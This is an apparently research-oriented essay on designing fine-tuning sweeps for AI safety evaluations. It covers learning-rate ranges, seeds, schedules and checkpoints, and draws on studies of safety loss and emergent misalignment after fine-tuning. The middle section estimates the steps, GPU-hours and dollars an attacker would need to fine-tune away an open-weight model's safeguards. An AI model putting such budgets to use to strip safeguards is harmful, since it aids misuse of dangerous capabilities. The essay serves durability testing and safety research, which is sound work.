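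OpenAI's fine-tuning service sets the batch size, epochs and learning rate automatically unless the user overrides them. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends starting with the automatic values, then adding one or two epochs if the model doesn't follow the training data closely enough, and raising the learning rate multiplier if training doesn't seem to converge. Developers who follow this advice train more strongly when their first result disappoints them, so a sweep limited to the defaults would miss some ordinary runs.

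However, OpenAI is closing this service. It stopped accepting jobs from new organisations on 7 May 2026, and active customers will lose the ability to create jobs on 6 January 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. Safety results from the service will apply to fewer and fewer current developers, and any range based on a provider's documentation should be dated.

### When a high learning rate is realistic

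Ordinary developers choose settings mainly for task performance, which can lead them to higher learning rates than safety researchers test. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three chat models at learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. They used LoRA for one epoch on each of seven tasks, including school mathematics, medical questions, coding and translation. The training sets contained about 7,000 to 10,000 examples and were not intended to weaken safety.

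The higher rate caused substantially more safety loss in all three models on most tasks, but it also generally gave better task accuracy. Mistral-7B lost much of its remaining safety even at the lower rate, but it was already weak before fine-tuning. It gave unsafe answers to 65.5% of the harmful prompts in the DirectHarm4 benchmark at that point, compared with 12.75% for Llama3-8B and 9.5% for Qwen2.5-7B.

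The next table gives results at the higher rate. The unsafe-answer rates are averages over DirectHarm4 and two other benchmarks, so subtracting the starting figures above from them would not give the exact change.

| Model | Unsafe answers, average over seven tasks | Range across tasks | Accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) | Accuracy on medical questions (MedQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 20.2% | 14.0% to 31.0% | 66.2% | 62.4% |
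| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1% | 15.6% to 21.1% | 76.8% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 67.5% to 90.3% | 54.4% | 56.7% |

The choice of task also matters. Training on GSM8K produced the highest rate of unsafe answers in Llama3 and Mistral but the lowest in Qwen2.5, so no single task was the worst case for all three.

An earlier study led by Eiras concluded that benign users were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident through task-specific fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such work may have underestimated the risk by using conservative learning rates and models with stronger initial safety. Their comparison supports the first explanation, since changing the learning rate changed how much safety each model lost. But they compared only two rates, so the results can't show whether the loss grows steadily between them or occurs mostly near the higher one.

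DataRx chooses safety examples to mix into the training data, and its main comparison has a similar gap. On Llama3, the average rate of unsafe answers was 13.7% with the examples DataRx chose and 59.2% with examples chosen at random from the same safety dataset. All those runs used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and one epoch. The comparison did not cover longer runs or learning rates where developers need less help, so how well the method works there is unknown.

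A learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ is plausible for LoRA. It is only twice Qwen Cloud's default. Zhang and colleagues used a scaling ratio of 2, so an AWS user could match their effective rate by choosing 10⁻⁴ and a ratio of 4. The higher rate also gave better accuracy on most tasks, which is the result most developers check. It can also cost less, since a higher rate often reaches a given training loss in fewer steps.

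The best counterevidence is that Kim and colleagues found safer settings, which suggests that developers often don't need a damaging rate. But a developer who never tests safety can't tell which of two equally helpful settings is safer. The objection is stronger for full fine-tuning, where 2 × 10⁻⁴ is ten times the official Llama-2 rate and LoRA experiments provide little evidence about whether anyone would have reason to use that rate.

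Researchers can find the realistic range for a particular model and task by measuring task performance across the sweep and keeping the learning rates that produce a model a developer would plausibly accept. Suppose task accuracy is 70%, 74%, 76%, 75% and 52% at rates of 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. If a developer would accept a model within two points of the best score, the realistic range runs from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. Researchers have to fix the tolerance before they look at the safety results, and repeat the measurement for each model, partly because the best learning rate can change with model size.

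The same rule excludes settings that are too weak. At a very low learning rate, the model barely learns the task and its safety barely changes. Including many such runs would raise the share of "safe" settings, but an ordinary developer would learn nothing useful from them.

### From a budget to a number of steps

Deliberate misuse needs a different limit, because the attacker is trying to remove the safeguard, not to score well on an ordinary task. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model whose weights anyone can download, so a defence can at best make removing them laborious. Anyone claiming that such a model's safeguards are durable therefore has to specify the attacker's budget.

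Three calculations connect a number of steps to the computing it requires:

tokens = batch size × sequence length × steps

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPU-hours = operations ÷ (operations per second on one GPU × 3,600)

The factor of 6 applies to full fine-tuning. For each token, the forward pass takes 2 operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, and computing the gradients takes about 4 more. LoRA needs roughly 4 in total because it skips the gradients of the frozen weights.

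Training an 8-billion-parameter model for 10,000 steps, with a batch size of 16 and sequences of 2,048 tokens, processes 16 × 2,048 × 10,000, or about 328 million tokens. This takes 6 × 8 billion × 328 million operations, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁹.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that each Nvidia H100 performed about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 56% of its theoretical maximum, when pretraining models of 6.9 billion parameters. At that speed, the example takes about 8 GPU-hours.

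Fine-tuning on a few GPUs may be much less efficient. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs for their longest fine-tuning runs, which processed 305 million tokens each. The formula predicts 6.3 GPU-hours for one of these runs. If the 17 hours refer to a single run, it took 34 GPU-hours, more than five times the prediction. If they cover all four runs, each took 8.5 GPU-hours. At the slower rate, the 8-billion-parameter example would take about 42 GPU-hours, so a cautious planner would allow for anything from 8 to 42.

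GPU rental prices change often, but at an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, the run would cost between about $23 and $127. That broadly agrees with the cost in Casper and colleagues' estimate that thousands of steps "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars". To finish in minutes, however, the actor would need shorter examples or more GPUs, since even 1,000 of these steps take about 47 minutes on one H100 at the faster speed. With 200-token conversations and no padding, each step would cost about a tenth as much.

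The budget also has to cover failed attempts. At the same illustrative price, $1,000 buys about 333 GPU-hours. That is enough for one run of between 79,000 and 426,000 steps, or for 40 runs (the number of trials in TamperBench's search) of about 2,000 to 10,600 steps each. An attacker who doesn't know the best learning rate has good reason to prefer the 40 runs, so an evaluation that assumes one long run may test a weaker attacker than the budget implies.

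An actor could run out of data before running out of compute. At a batch size of 16, 10,000 steps require 160,000 examples. An actor with only 1,000 would have to use each one 160 times, which is different from training on fresh text. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle obtaining the data would be. The report of a durability test should include the number of distinct examples as well as the number of steps, because some actors are limited by data and others by compute.

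### How far durability tests have gone

O'Brien and colleagues ran some of the longest published tests of whether a model resists tampering better if it never learned the dangerous material. They pretrained models on 550 billion tokens, either with or without documents related to dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. They tested the models on harmless multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. On 868 questions that excluded the easiest to guess, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the two filtered models scored 34.7% and 33.9%. Random guessing would score 25%.

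The longest fine-tuning runs made two passes over a collection of biology papers related to the removed material, with a batch size of 16 and up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this training. O'Brien and colleagues report that this resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models with defences added after pretraining, such as circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful text.

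O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text with the same training settings. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not improve, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Someone fine-tuning on ordinary data could therefore disable circuit breaking by accident.

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues compiled the largest settings used in ten earlier papers that fine-tuned models of at least one billion parameters to bring out dual-use biology knowledge. The lead authors were Hu, Fan, Che, Sheshadri, Muhamed, Tamirisa, Qi, Qian, Deeb and Łucki. The maximum values listed for a paper may come from different experiments.

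| Lead author | Maximum steps | Maximum batch size | Maximum distinct examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| Fan | 15 | 4 | 20 |
| Che | 16 | 64 | 128 |
| Sheshadri | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Muhamed | 398 | 32 | 1,273 |
| Tamirisa | 500 | 128 | 54,258 |
| Qi | 1,000 | 64 | 50,000 |
| Qian | 1,470 | 4 | 735 |
| Deeb | 1,570 | 4 | 628 |
| Łucki | 3,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| O'Brien | 10,000 | 16 | 80,000 |

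Half of the earlier papers ran for no more than 398 steps. Some safeguards failed well before the end of a run, so a short run does not always mean the test was inadequate. The ranking depends on whether length is measured in steps or examples. Łucki's 3,000 steps at a batch size of 1 processed at most 3,000 examples, while 500 steps at a batch size of 128 would process 64,000. The comparison also leaves out learning rates.

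Who runs the test also matters. Casper and colleagues observe that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. In second-party tests, run by researchers other than the defence's developers, the best result they know of is resistance to only several hundred steps.

Part of that gap may come from different units. Ten thousand examples make 625 steps at a batch size of 16 and about 156 at a batch size of 64, so both figures could describe the same run. But units cannot explain all of the gap, because independent testers have broken defences designed to resist tampering. A team testing its own defence also has less reason to search hard for settings that defeat it.

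No other group appears to have tested the filtered models on this scale yet. The later paper describes them as resisting thousands of steps, but this is not independent confirmation because Casper and O'Brien led both papers.

*Deep Ignorance* used long fine-tuning runs but tested little of the learning-rate range. All four main runs, two with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA, used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which Zhang and colleagues consider conservative for LoRA. The plots show the mean and spread of the four runs, but a durability claim depends on the most damaging run.

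The 10,000-step result also concerns knowledge, whereas refusal is a tendency to respond in a certain way. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering would protect tendencies less well than knowledge. They tested this on 1.7-billion-parameter models trained by another team, one of them on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. After about 1,200 steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. The models were small, but the finding is a good reason not to apply the 10,000-step result to refusal.

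An independent team could extend the biology result by repeating the LoRA runs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for 1,000 steps. Each run would have the same product of learning rate and steps as the original but need about a tenth of the compute. If the pattern in the model-organism experiments holds here, these runs could also be a much stronger test.

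## Allocating a limited number of runs

Even a realistic range contains far more combinations of learning rate and training length than a team can run, so the team should allocate its runs according to what it wants to show. For a typicality claim or a dose-response curve, it needs points across the whole range and repeated seeds, so that the estimated response is about equally reliable everywhere. For a durability claim, it needs to find the worst case, so it should use each result to choose the next run and return to the settings that have done the most harm so far.

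Google's *Quasi-random search* similarly recommends, for ordinary tuning, spreading trials evenly while a team is still learning how the settings behave, and switching to adaptive methods once it only wants the best result. Evenly spread runs also remain useful if the question changes. A team that used them to measure refusal can test the same models for honesty, whereas a search for the settings where refusals are lost may have put few runs where honesty changes.

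### How a search distorts the map

Bayesian optimisation is a common adaptive method. After each run, the program fits a statistical model to the results so far, which predicts the outcome at every untried setting and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. In one version, adapted here to a search for harm, the program next runs the setting with the highest score:

score = predicted harm + τ × uncertainty

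A small τ keeps the search close to the worst results it has found, and a large τ sends it to unexplored settings more often. Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots*, tested using the trials from such a search to plot the effect of one setting. On a function whose true shape they knew, the trials clustered in promising regions, and the predictions were less accurate elsewhere. The usual plot averages over all regions with equal weight, so errors from the sparsely sampled ones distort the curve. Moosbauer and colleagues recommend adding confidence bands and plotting well-explored regions separately.

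Repeating runs adaptively creates another bias. If a team gives more seeds only to learning rates that looked harmful at first, the extra runs pull an unusually harmful first result back towards the truth, while a rate with an unusually mild first result gets no more runs and its average stays too low. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that, under fairly general conditions, adaptive collection puts the expected average of every option at or below its true value.

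Their smallest example has two options, each tried once, with a third trial going to whichever did better (the first option wins ties). If the options succeed with probabilities μ₁ and μ₂, the bias in the first one's average is −½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂. For two learning rates that each break a safeguard in half of all runs, the bias is −1/16 for both. On average, each would appear to break it 43.75% of the time, and so look safer than it is.

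The worst result from a search tends to overstate harm. If 40 settings are equally harmful and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of the 40 results will on average be about 6.5 points above the true mean. Some of that excess is real harm, since an attacker can keep the one unusually harmful model, but the part that comes from a lucky draw of test questions or a lenient judge doesn't help an attacker. A team should therefore retest the most harmful model on fresh questions, and rerun its settings with new seeds if it wants to report how harmful they usually are.

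The share of search trials that broke the safeguard doesn't estimate how often typical settings would break it. If 30 of 40 trials broke it, all 30 may have used nearly the same setting.

Adaptive sampling can still help map a response if runs are concentrated around the right feature. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* used simulations to compare six procedures for estimating the threshold at which people notice a stimulus. In most conditions, the adaptive procedures estimated the threshold with a bias below 0.1°, while evenly spaced stimuli gave biases of up to 0.4°. Some simple adaptive procedures did much worse in difficult conditions, with errors as large as 1.5°. For fine-tuning, this supports adding runs where the response changes quickly, which is not necessarily where it is most harmful.

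### Spacing the points

Learning rates should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, because adding 10⁻⁵ to a rate of 10⁻⁵ doubles every update, while adding it to a rate of 10⁻³ hardly matters. With half-decade spacing, each rate is √10 (about 3.2) times the previous one, and seven rates cover 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. Seven linearly spaced rates over the same range would jump from 10⁻⁶ to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, skipping the defaults of Together AI, Qwen Cloud and IBM.

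Coarse-to-fine refinement starts with widely spaced rates and then adds points where neighbouring results differ most. If the first runs show little harm at 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and a lot at 10⁻⁴, the team can add three rates between them, evenly spaced on a log scale. This method doesn't cause the averaging bias that Nie and colleagues describe, provided the number of seeds at each rate doesn't depend on the results at that rate. Rerunning only the rates with surprising results would introduce that bias.

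A grid, which tries every combination of chosen values, works well for one or two settings but wastes runs when there are more. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of 60 runs and six settings. A grid can cover only about two values of each setting, since 2⁶ is 64, whereas random search tries 60 different values of each. Random search is therefore much better at finding good values when only a few settings matter. It is also easier to extend, because a team can add random points one at a time but has to refine a grid in whole layers.

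Random search also lets a team calculate how large a harmful region it could have missed. If harmful settings fill a fraction *p* of the range, the chance that *K* random runs include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. Forty runs have a 95% chance of finding a harmful region that fills 7% of the range, but six runs have that chance only if the region fills 39%. The fraction is measured on the scale from which the team draws its settings, which should be logarithmic for learning rates. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) uses this reasoning to estimate how many runs a search needs. If the target region covers half the range of each setting that matters, a 95% chance of finding it requires 5 runs when one setting matters, 11 when two do and 23 when three do.

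Bayesian optimisation can find a narrow bad region with fewer runs because it uses earlier results to choose later runs. It has few chances to do this when a team trains 20 models at once. In Google's experience, adaptive methods rarely beat an evenly spread search with twice as many runs when many runs happen in parallel, although Google calls this evidence anecdotal. Bayesian optimisation is a good choice for a worst-case search when there is time to run trials in sequence. *TamperBench* used an automated search of this general kind for its 40 trials.

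### Stopping weak runs early

Successive halving saves compute by abandoning runs that look weak. Suppose a team starts 16 runs and drops the weaker half every 100 steps until one run reaches 500. This takes 3,100 steps instead of the 8,000 needed to finish all 16 runs. *Hyperband* (2016) combines versions of this procedure that differ in how quickly they drop runs. In most of its experiments, the version that dropped them fastest did best, and the paper calls aggressive early stopping "generally safe for neural network tasks".

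That conclusion concerns ordinary tuning, where runs with high error early on usually still have high error later. As *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) points out, successive halving relies on the discarded learning curves not crossing the retained ones later. Safety effects can badly violate this condition.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned twelve open models on code with hidden security flaws, using two seeds for each. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code and measured misalignment at checkpoints during about 40 steps of training. In seven combinations of model and seed, the insecure-code model became significantly more misaligned than the secure-code copy. The last checkpoint before this happened ranged from step 8 to step 36, and in four of the seven it came after step 20. A team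 that stopped runs halfway through if they showed no misalignment would have missed those four.

Stopping once the model had learned the task would also have risked missing the misalignment, since on average the models had acquired 93% of the coding skill before it appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein see this as good news for developers, who can avoid the problem by stopping early. But researchers measuring whether an effect exists can't rule it out from a run that was stopped early, because the effect might have appeared with more training.

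The timing also depends on the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead, misalignment appeared at about 39% of task progress, so an early check would have worked better. A team studying new data can't know which pattern to expect, so it should stop a run early only if training has failed, for instance because the model produces gibberish. It should still record the failed run, because it marks the upper end of the usable range.

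### How far to extend the range

A sweep should range from a learning rate too low for the model to learn the training task to one high enough to damage its general capability. A team needs the low end to tell whether the safety effect begins before, with or after task learning. If the sweep doesn't reach the high end, a flat curve may mean only that training was too weak.

In ordinary tuning, Google considers a range suspicious if the best result lies near its edge. That check doesn't work when a safeguard appears to hold at every learning rate tested, because there is no best or worst point. The range can still be bounded by rates too low for the model to learn the task and rates high enough to damage its general capability.

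In their GPT-4o experiment, Schreiber and Goldstein did not test low enough learning rates. At 0.03 times OpenAI's default, the lowest rate they tried, the model kept 97.7% of its task performance, while its misalignment gap over the secure-code model fell from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale. The remaining gap was still significant. A lower rate might have removed it with little loss of task performance, or task learning might have collapsed first. Further runs at lower rates would be needed to find out which.

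A dose-response curve usually needs a wider range of learning rates than a claim covers. The endpoints of that range also depend on training length, because a rate too low to teach the task in 100 steps may teach it in 5,000.

### Which other settings to hold fixed

Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, part of its Deep Learning Tuning Playbook, sorts hyperparameters into three groups. Scientific hyperparameters are the ones whose effect the experiment measures. Nuisance hyperparameters need retuning for each value of a scientific one to keep the comparison fair. Fixed hyperparameters stay the same throughout, and the conclusions may not hold for other values of them.

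Google normally treats the learning rate as a nuisance hyperparameter. In a dose-response study, the learning rate and the number of steps are both scientific hyperparameters. When a study compares two defences or two training methods, the learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter again, since each defence or method may need its own range of rates. A hyperparameter's role can change within one project, so a team should decide it separately for each claim.

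The team should keep the batch size fixed if possible, because changing it also changes the number of steps per epoch. If hardware limits require a different batch size, they should recheck both ends of the learning-rate range instead of reusing the old rates.

LoRA rank can usually stay fixed too. Thinking Machines, which runs the fine-tuning service Tinker, reports in its *LoRA primer* that the best learning rate doesn't depend on the rank. Its *SL Hyperparameters* tutorial compares losses on held-out examples for DeepSeek V3.1 Base after 780 steps. Doubling the rank from 2 to 4 at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ lowered the loss from 0.4842 to 0.4826. Increasing the learning rate to 10⁻³ at rank 4 raised it to 0.4904, a change about five times as large. The tutorial suggests starting with three learning rates and two ranks, which is sensible for tuning but uses six runs to test three learning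 rates.

These results are about loss, so they don't rule out an effect of rank on safety. They may also depend on how Tinker scales the added matrices, which is another reason to fix the ratio of alpha to rank. *An Emergent Mirage* compared two setups with different ranks, learning rates and ratios of alpha to rank (256 in one, 2 in the other). Both gave similar results, but if they had differed, any of these settings could have been the cause.

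The schedule should keep the same shape at every learning rate. If a team has to change the shape, the peak rate needs retuning, as when *BLOCK-EM* halved the rate for its constant schedule. Google warns against retuning too many settings at once, because a small budget would leave each one poorly tuned.

### A plan for 24 runs

Suppose a team wants to know how fine-tuning on a bad-advice dataset affects misalignment in one model. All runs use the same number of steps, and saved checkpoints give some information about shorter training. In the first seven runs, 2% of answers are misaligned at a learning rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and 31% at 10⁻⁴, so the team adds three rates between them.

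| Training data | Learning rates | Seeds per rate | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, coarse sweep | 10⁻⁶, 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ | 1 | 7 |
| Bad advice, around the transition | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵, 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 | 9 |
| Benign-data control | 10⁻⁵, 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 4 |
| Positive control | 10⁻⁵, 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 4 |

The team should run the learning rates 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ first. If the model already learns the task at 10⁻⁶, or keeps its general capability at 10⁻³, the team has to shift or widen the coarse range before starting the other runs.

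Repeated seeds belong near the transition because a small random difference there can decide whether the effect appears. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, three of the twelve models showed significant misalignment with one seed but not the other. If an effect appears in half of all runs at a given learning rate, a single run misses it half the time, while three runs all miss it only one time in eight.

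Suppose the repeated runs give 3%, 5% and 2% at the lowest of the three rates; 4%, 22% and 9% at the middle rate; and 27%, 24% and 30% at the highest. The transition is real, since the new runs reproduce it without the two points that first suggested it. The spread is much larger at the middle rate than at the other two, so a single error bar for the whole curve would mislead, and the plot should show all nine results.

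The benign-data control uses harmless examples that match the bad advice in topic, number and length. Matching the length guards against false effects like the one *An Emergent Mirage* traced to unequal lengths. Schreiber and Goldstein used secure code as their benign control, and even that caused some loss of alignment. At each shared learning rate, the difference between the bad-advice run and this control estimates the effect of the bad content. The positive control uses data already known to cause misalignment, to check that a flat curve isn't due to a test that can't detect misalignment.

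If the seven coarse runs show no transition, the nine repeated runs should go just below the rate at which general capability starts to fall. Training there is as strong as it can be without damaging the model, so an effect the coarse sweep missed is most likely to appear there. Even if none appears, 24 runs with one dataset and one batch size can't support a general durability claim. A team that wants to make that claim should spend most of its budget on a worst-case search.

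### What six runs can support

With six runs, a team could train on the bad advice at 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, and run each control once at 10⁻⁴. This might show a large effect and where it begins, to within a factor of ten. The team couldn't make claims about the exact threshold, the shape of the curve or the variation between seeds, and it could miss a peak between two of the rates. It also couldn't claim that a safeguard is durable, or that one method is slightly safer than another. A null result would mean only that these runs showed no effect.

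If the claim is only that the effect can happen, it is better to use six runs for three seeds on the bad advice and three on the benign control, all at one plausible learning rate. If the two datasets had the same effect, all three bad-advice runs would score worse than all three controls with probability 1 in 20. This design can't show how the effect changes with learning rate, but it provides some protection against mistaking a lucky seed for an effect.

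### The cost of evaluation

Testing the models can cost more than training them. For each model they tested, Schreiber and Goldstein generated three completions for each of 240 prompts and had another model score all 720. They scored over a million responses in total.

Suppose each run in the 24-run plan trains on 5,400 examples of 300 tokens and saves eight checkpoints. Training processes about 39 million tokens, and testing every checkpoint with 720 completions of the same length generates about 41 million. Generation needs fewer calculations per token than training but uses the hardware less efficiently, because the model generates each completion one token at a time. The judge must also score all 138,240 completions, and the capability tests require more computing. *TamperBench* reduced the computing for its capability tests by using 560 questions from a larger test of general knowledge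 and reasoning.

Teams can often generate fewer completions per prompt without losing much precision. If 10% of answers are misaligned and answers are independent, sampling error is about 1.1 points with three completions for each of 240 prompts and 1.9 points with one. If results also vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, the combined error for one run rises only from about 4.2 to 4.4 points. The change would cut evaluation compute by two-thirds, and teams could use the savings to run more seeds.

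Reducing the number of prompts is riskier. *An Emergent Mirage* used 50 answers to each of eight questions, which gives a precise result for those questions but little information about others. Schreiber and Goldstein note that in the original study of emergent misalignment, eight questions chosen after the fact because they gave interesting answers produced a misalignment rate of 20%, compared with 6% for the 48 preregistered questions.

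## Checkpoints from one run or separate shorter runs

To measure the effect of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, a team can train once for 1,000 steps and save checkpoints along the way, or train four models separately. The 24-run plan above used checkpoints because they need no extra training. But if the learning rate falls during the run, the checkpoint at step 250 is not the model that a 250-step run would have produced.

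### The schedule arithmetic

Suppose the learning rate falls linearly from a peak of η to zero over T steps. At step *t* the rate is η(1 − *t*/T), and the rates up to that point add up to about

η × (*t* − *t*²/2T)

With linear decay, the learning rate of a run that ends at step *t* falls to zero at that step, and its rates add up to η*t*/2. A checkpoint taken at step *t* of a longer run of T steps has therefore received 2 − *t*/T times as much total learning rate as the shorter run. The table uses a peak learning rate η of 10⁻⁴ and a long run of T = 1,000 steps.

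| Step | Current rate at the checkpoint | Summed rate, checkpoint | Summed rate, finished run of that length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 8.75 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0117 | 0.00625 | 1.875 |
| 250 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0219 | 0.0125 | 1.75 |
| 500 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0375 | 0.025 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

Choosing an earlier checkpoint from the long run can match the shorter run's summed learning rate but not its current learning rate. At step 134, the long run has the same summed rate as the finished 250-step run, but its current rate is still 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ and it has seen about half as many examples. The mismatch is slightly worse with cosine decay, where the long run's checkpoint at step 250 has a summed rate of 0.0238 and a current rate of 8.5 × 10⁻⁵.

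The excess is largest at the shortest lengths, so a curve drawn from these checkpoints will tend to rise too early and then flatten. If the falling learning rate itself restores some lost behaviour, the curve may turn down near the end, and a reader could mistake this for an effect of longer training.

The current learning rate can matter more than the cumulative learning rate. In *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026), networks reached 90% test accuracy after about 39 epochs on a 60-epoch cosine schedule, 58 on a 100-epoch schedule and 108 on a 200-epoch schedule. At epoch 39, the networks on the longest schedule had a higher cumulative learning rate than those on the shortest, but they were further from 90% accuracy. A statement such as "misalignment appears after 20 steps" may also depend on the planned length of the run.

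### What the final decay does

Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so a high learning rate keeps the weights jumping around the values they would otherwise settle on. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) compares this to a river valley. A high rate moves the model along the valley while it bounces between the steep sides, and lowering the rate reduces the bouncing.

The best-known evidence comes from pretraining. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele and colleagues (2024) trained language models on cosine schedules of several lengths. At each step, the model whose schedule ended there had the lowest prediction error. Checkpoints from longer schedules therefore understated how well the model would have performed in a run that finished at that step.

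In fine-tuning, the effect of the schedule depends on the learning rate. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared constant and cosine schedules for LoRA on Qwen3-8B, using two customer datasets and three batch sizes. At 10⁻⁴, the constant schedule gave slightly lower error on held-out examples in all six comparisons. At 3 × 10⁻⁴ there was no consistent difference, and at 10⁻³ the cosine schedule gave lower error in all six. At 3 × 10⁻³, the constant runs became unstable, and their final loss was on average 2.03 higher than that of the cosine runs, compared with 0.045 higher at 10⁻³.

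A run with a constant schedule receives about twice the total learning rate of a cosine run with the same peak, which probably explains why a constant schedule helps when the rate is too low. The constant run also breaks down sooner at the top of a sweep, so a team should choose the schedule before looking for the upper end of the learning-rate range.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained one model for eight epochs at a constant learning rate and compared it with an eight-epoch run whose rate decayed. The two had almost the same validation loss (0.13 and 0.14), but the constant run scored 0.15 on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval and the decayed run scored 0.39. The untuned model scored about 0.78. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the decay phase recovers much of the lost ability, but they call the result indicative because it comes from a single probe. However, the constant run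 also received more total learning rate, so it may have lost more ability in the first place. Continuing the constant run with a short decay would have separated these explanations, because if decay recovers ability, the score should rise as the rate falls.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found little difference between schedules at similar training loss, so emergent misalignment may depend less on the schedule. But a mid-run checkpoint and a finished run of the same length can have different losses, so that finding doesn't justify substituting one for the other.

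### What each option costs

| Option | Training steps for the four lengths | State of the learning rate when measured |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from one decaying run | 1,000 | Different at every length |
| Checkpoints from one constant-rate run | 1,000 | The same at every length, never lowered |
| Constant-rate run with decay branches | 1,175 | Zero at every length |
| Separate decaying runs | 1,875 | Zero at every length |

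All four options produce four models to evaluate, so only the training cost differs.

With a constant learning rate and the same seed and warm-up, a checkpoint at step 250 is equivalent to the final model of a separate 250-step run, because both result from exactly the same updates. However, these checkpoints don't represent the models developers get from tools that lower the rate during training.

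Decay branches avoid this drawback with a little more compute. The team trains a main run at a constant rate, copies it at chosen steps, and lowers the rate to zero in each copy while the main run continues unchanged. If the last fifth of each length is decay, branches that start at steps 100, 200, 400 and 800 last 25, 50, 100 and 200 steps. The main run takes 800 steps and the branches take 375. Branching saves more compute over separate runs as the number of lengths grows. Ten lengths from 100 to 1,000 steps take 5,500 steps as separate runs and 1,900 as branches, including the main run. Each copy must include the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights, or Adam will restart at the branch.

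A decay branch is a finished run on a schedule that holds the learning rate constant and then lowers it. The only approximation is using that schedule in place of an ordinary linear or cosine one. Hägele and colleagues found that the two kinds of schedule gave almost the same loss in a 210-million-parameter model when the rate fell over the last 20% of steps. Their experiments with three training lengths per model size needed about half the compute of separate cosine runs.

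For those experiments, Hägele and colleagues set the constant rate to half the peak of the cosine schedule. A fine-tuning team needs a similar adjustment, like the one in *BLOCK-EM*. At a peak of 10⁻⁴, the learning rates over a 250-step branch sum to 0.0225, compared with 0.0125 for linear decay. Halving the branch's peak lowers its sum to 0.01125, which is 10% below the linear-decay sum.

Later pretraining work mostly supports the method but shows that decay length matters. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes branching from a continuing run to produce finished models. In its tests with a smaller model, a 20,000-step decay within 100,000 steps gave a lower final loss than cosine decay. In *IMU-1* (2026), a decay over the last 20% of training matched cosine exactly, but the loss was 3.5% higher with a 10% decay and 1.5% higher with a 30% decay.

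Hägele and colleagues found that long runs could spend a smaller share of their steps on decay, as long as the decay contained enough steps. Fine-tuning runs are far shorter than the runs they studied, so they may need a larger share, and 25 decay steps may be too few. The experiments also mainly measured loss and general ability. Some benchmarks improved when the learning rate began to fall and others did not, and refusal could behave either way. A team can check by adding one ordinary 250-step run with linear decay and comparing it with the 250-step branch. This brings the total to 1,425 steps, still well below the 1,875 needed for separate runs.

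### Checkpoints from one run are not independent

Checkpoints from the same run share a seed, a data order and every earlier update. If the seed makes a run unusually harmful at step 250, the run will probably still be unusually harmful at step 500. Eight checkpoints from one run can therefore form a smooth curve without showing how different a second run's results would be.

Suppose that results at each length vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that any two checkpoints from one run have a correlation of ρ = 0.8. For estimating an average level, *m* checkpoints are worth

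*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent runs. Eight checkpoints are therefore worth about 1.2 runs. Error bars should come from resampling whole runs, since treating the checkpoints as eight separate runs would make them far too narrow.

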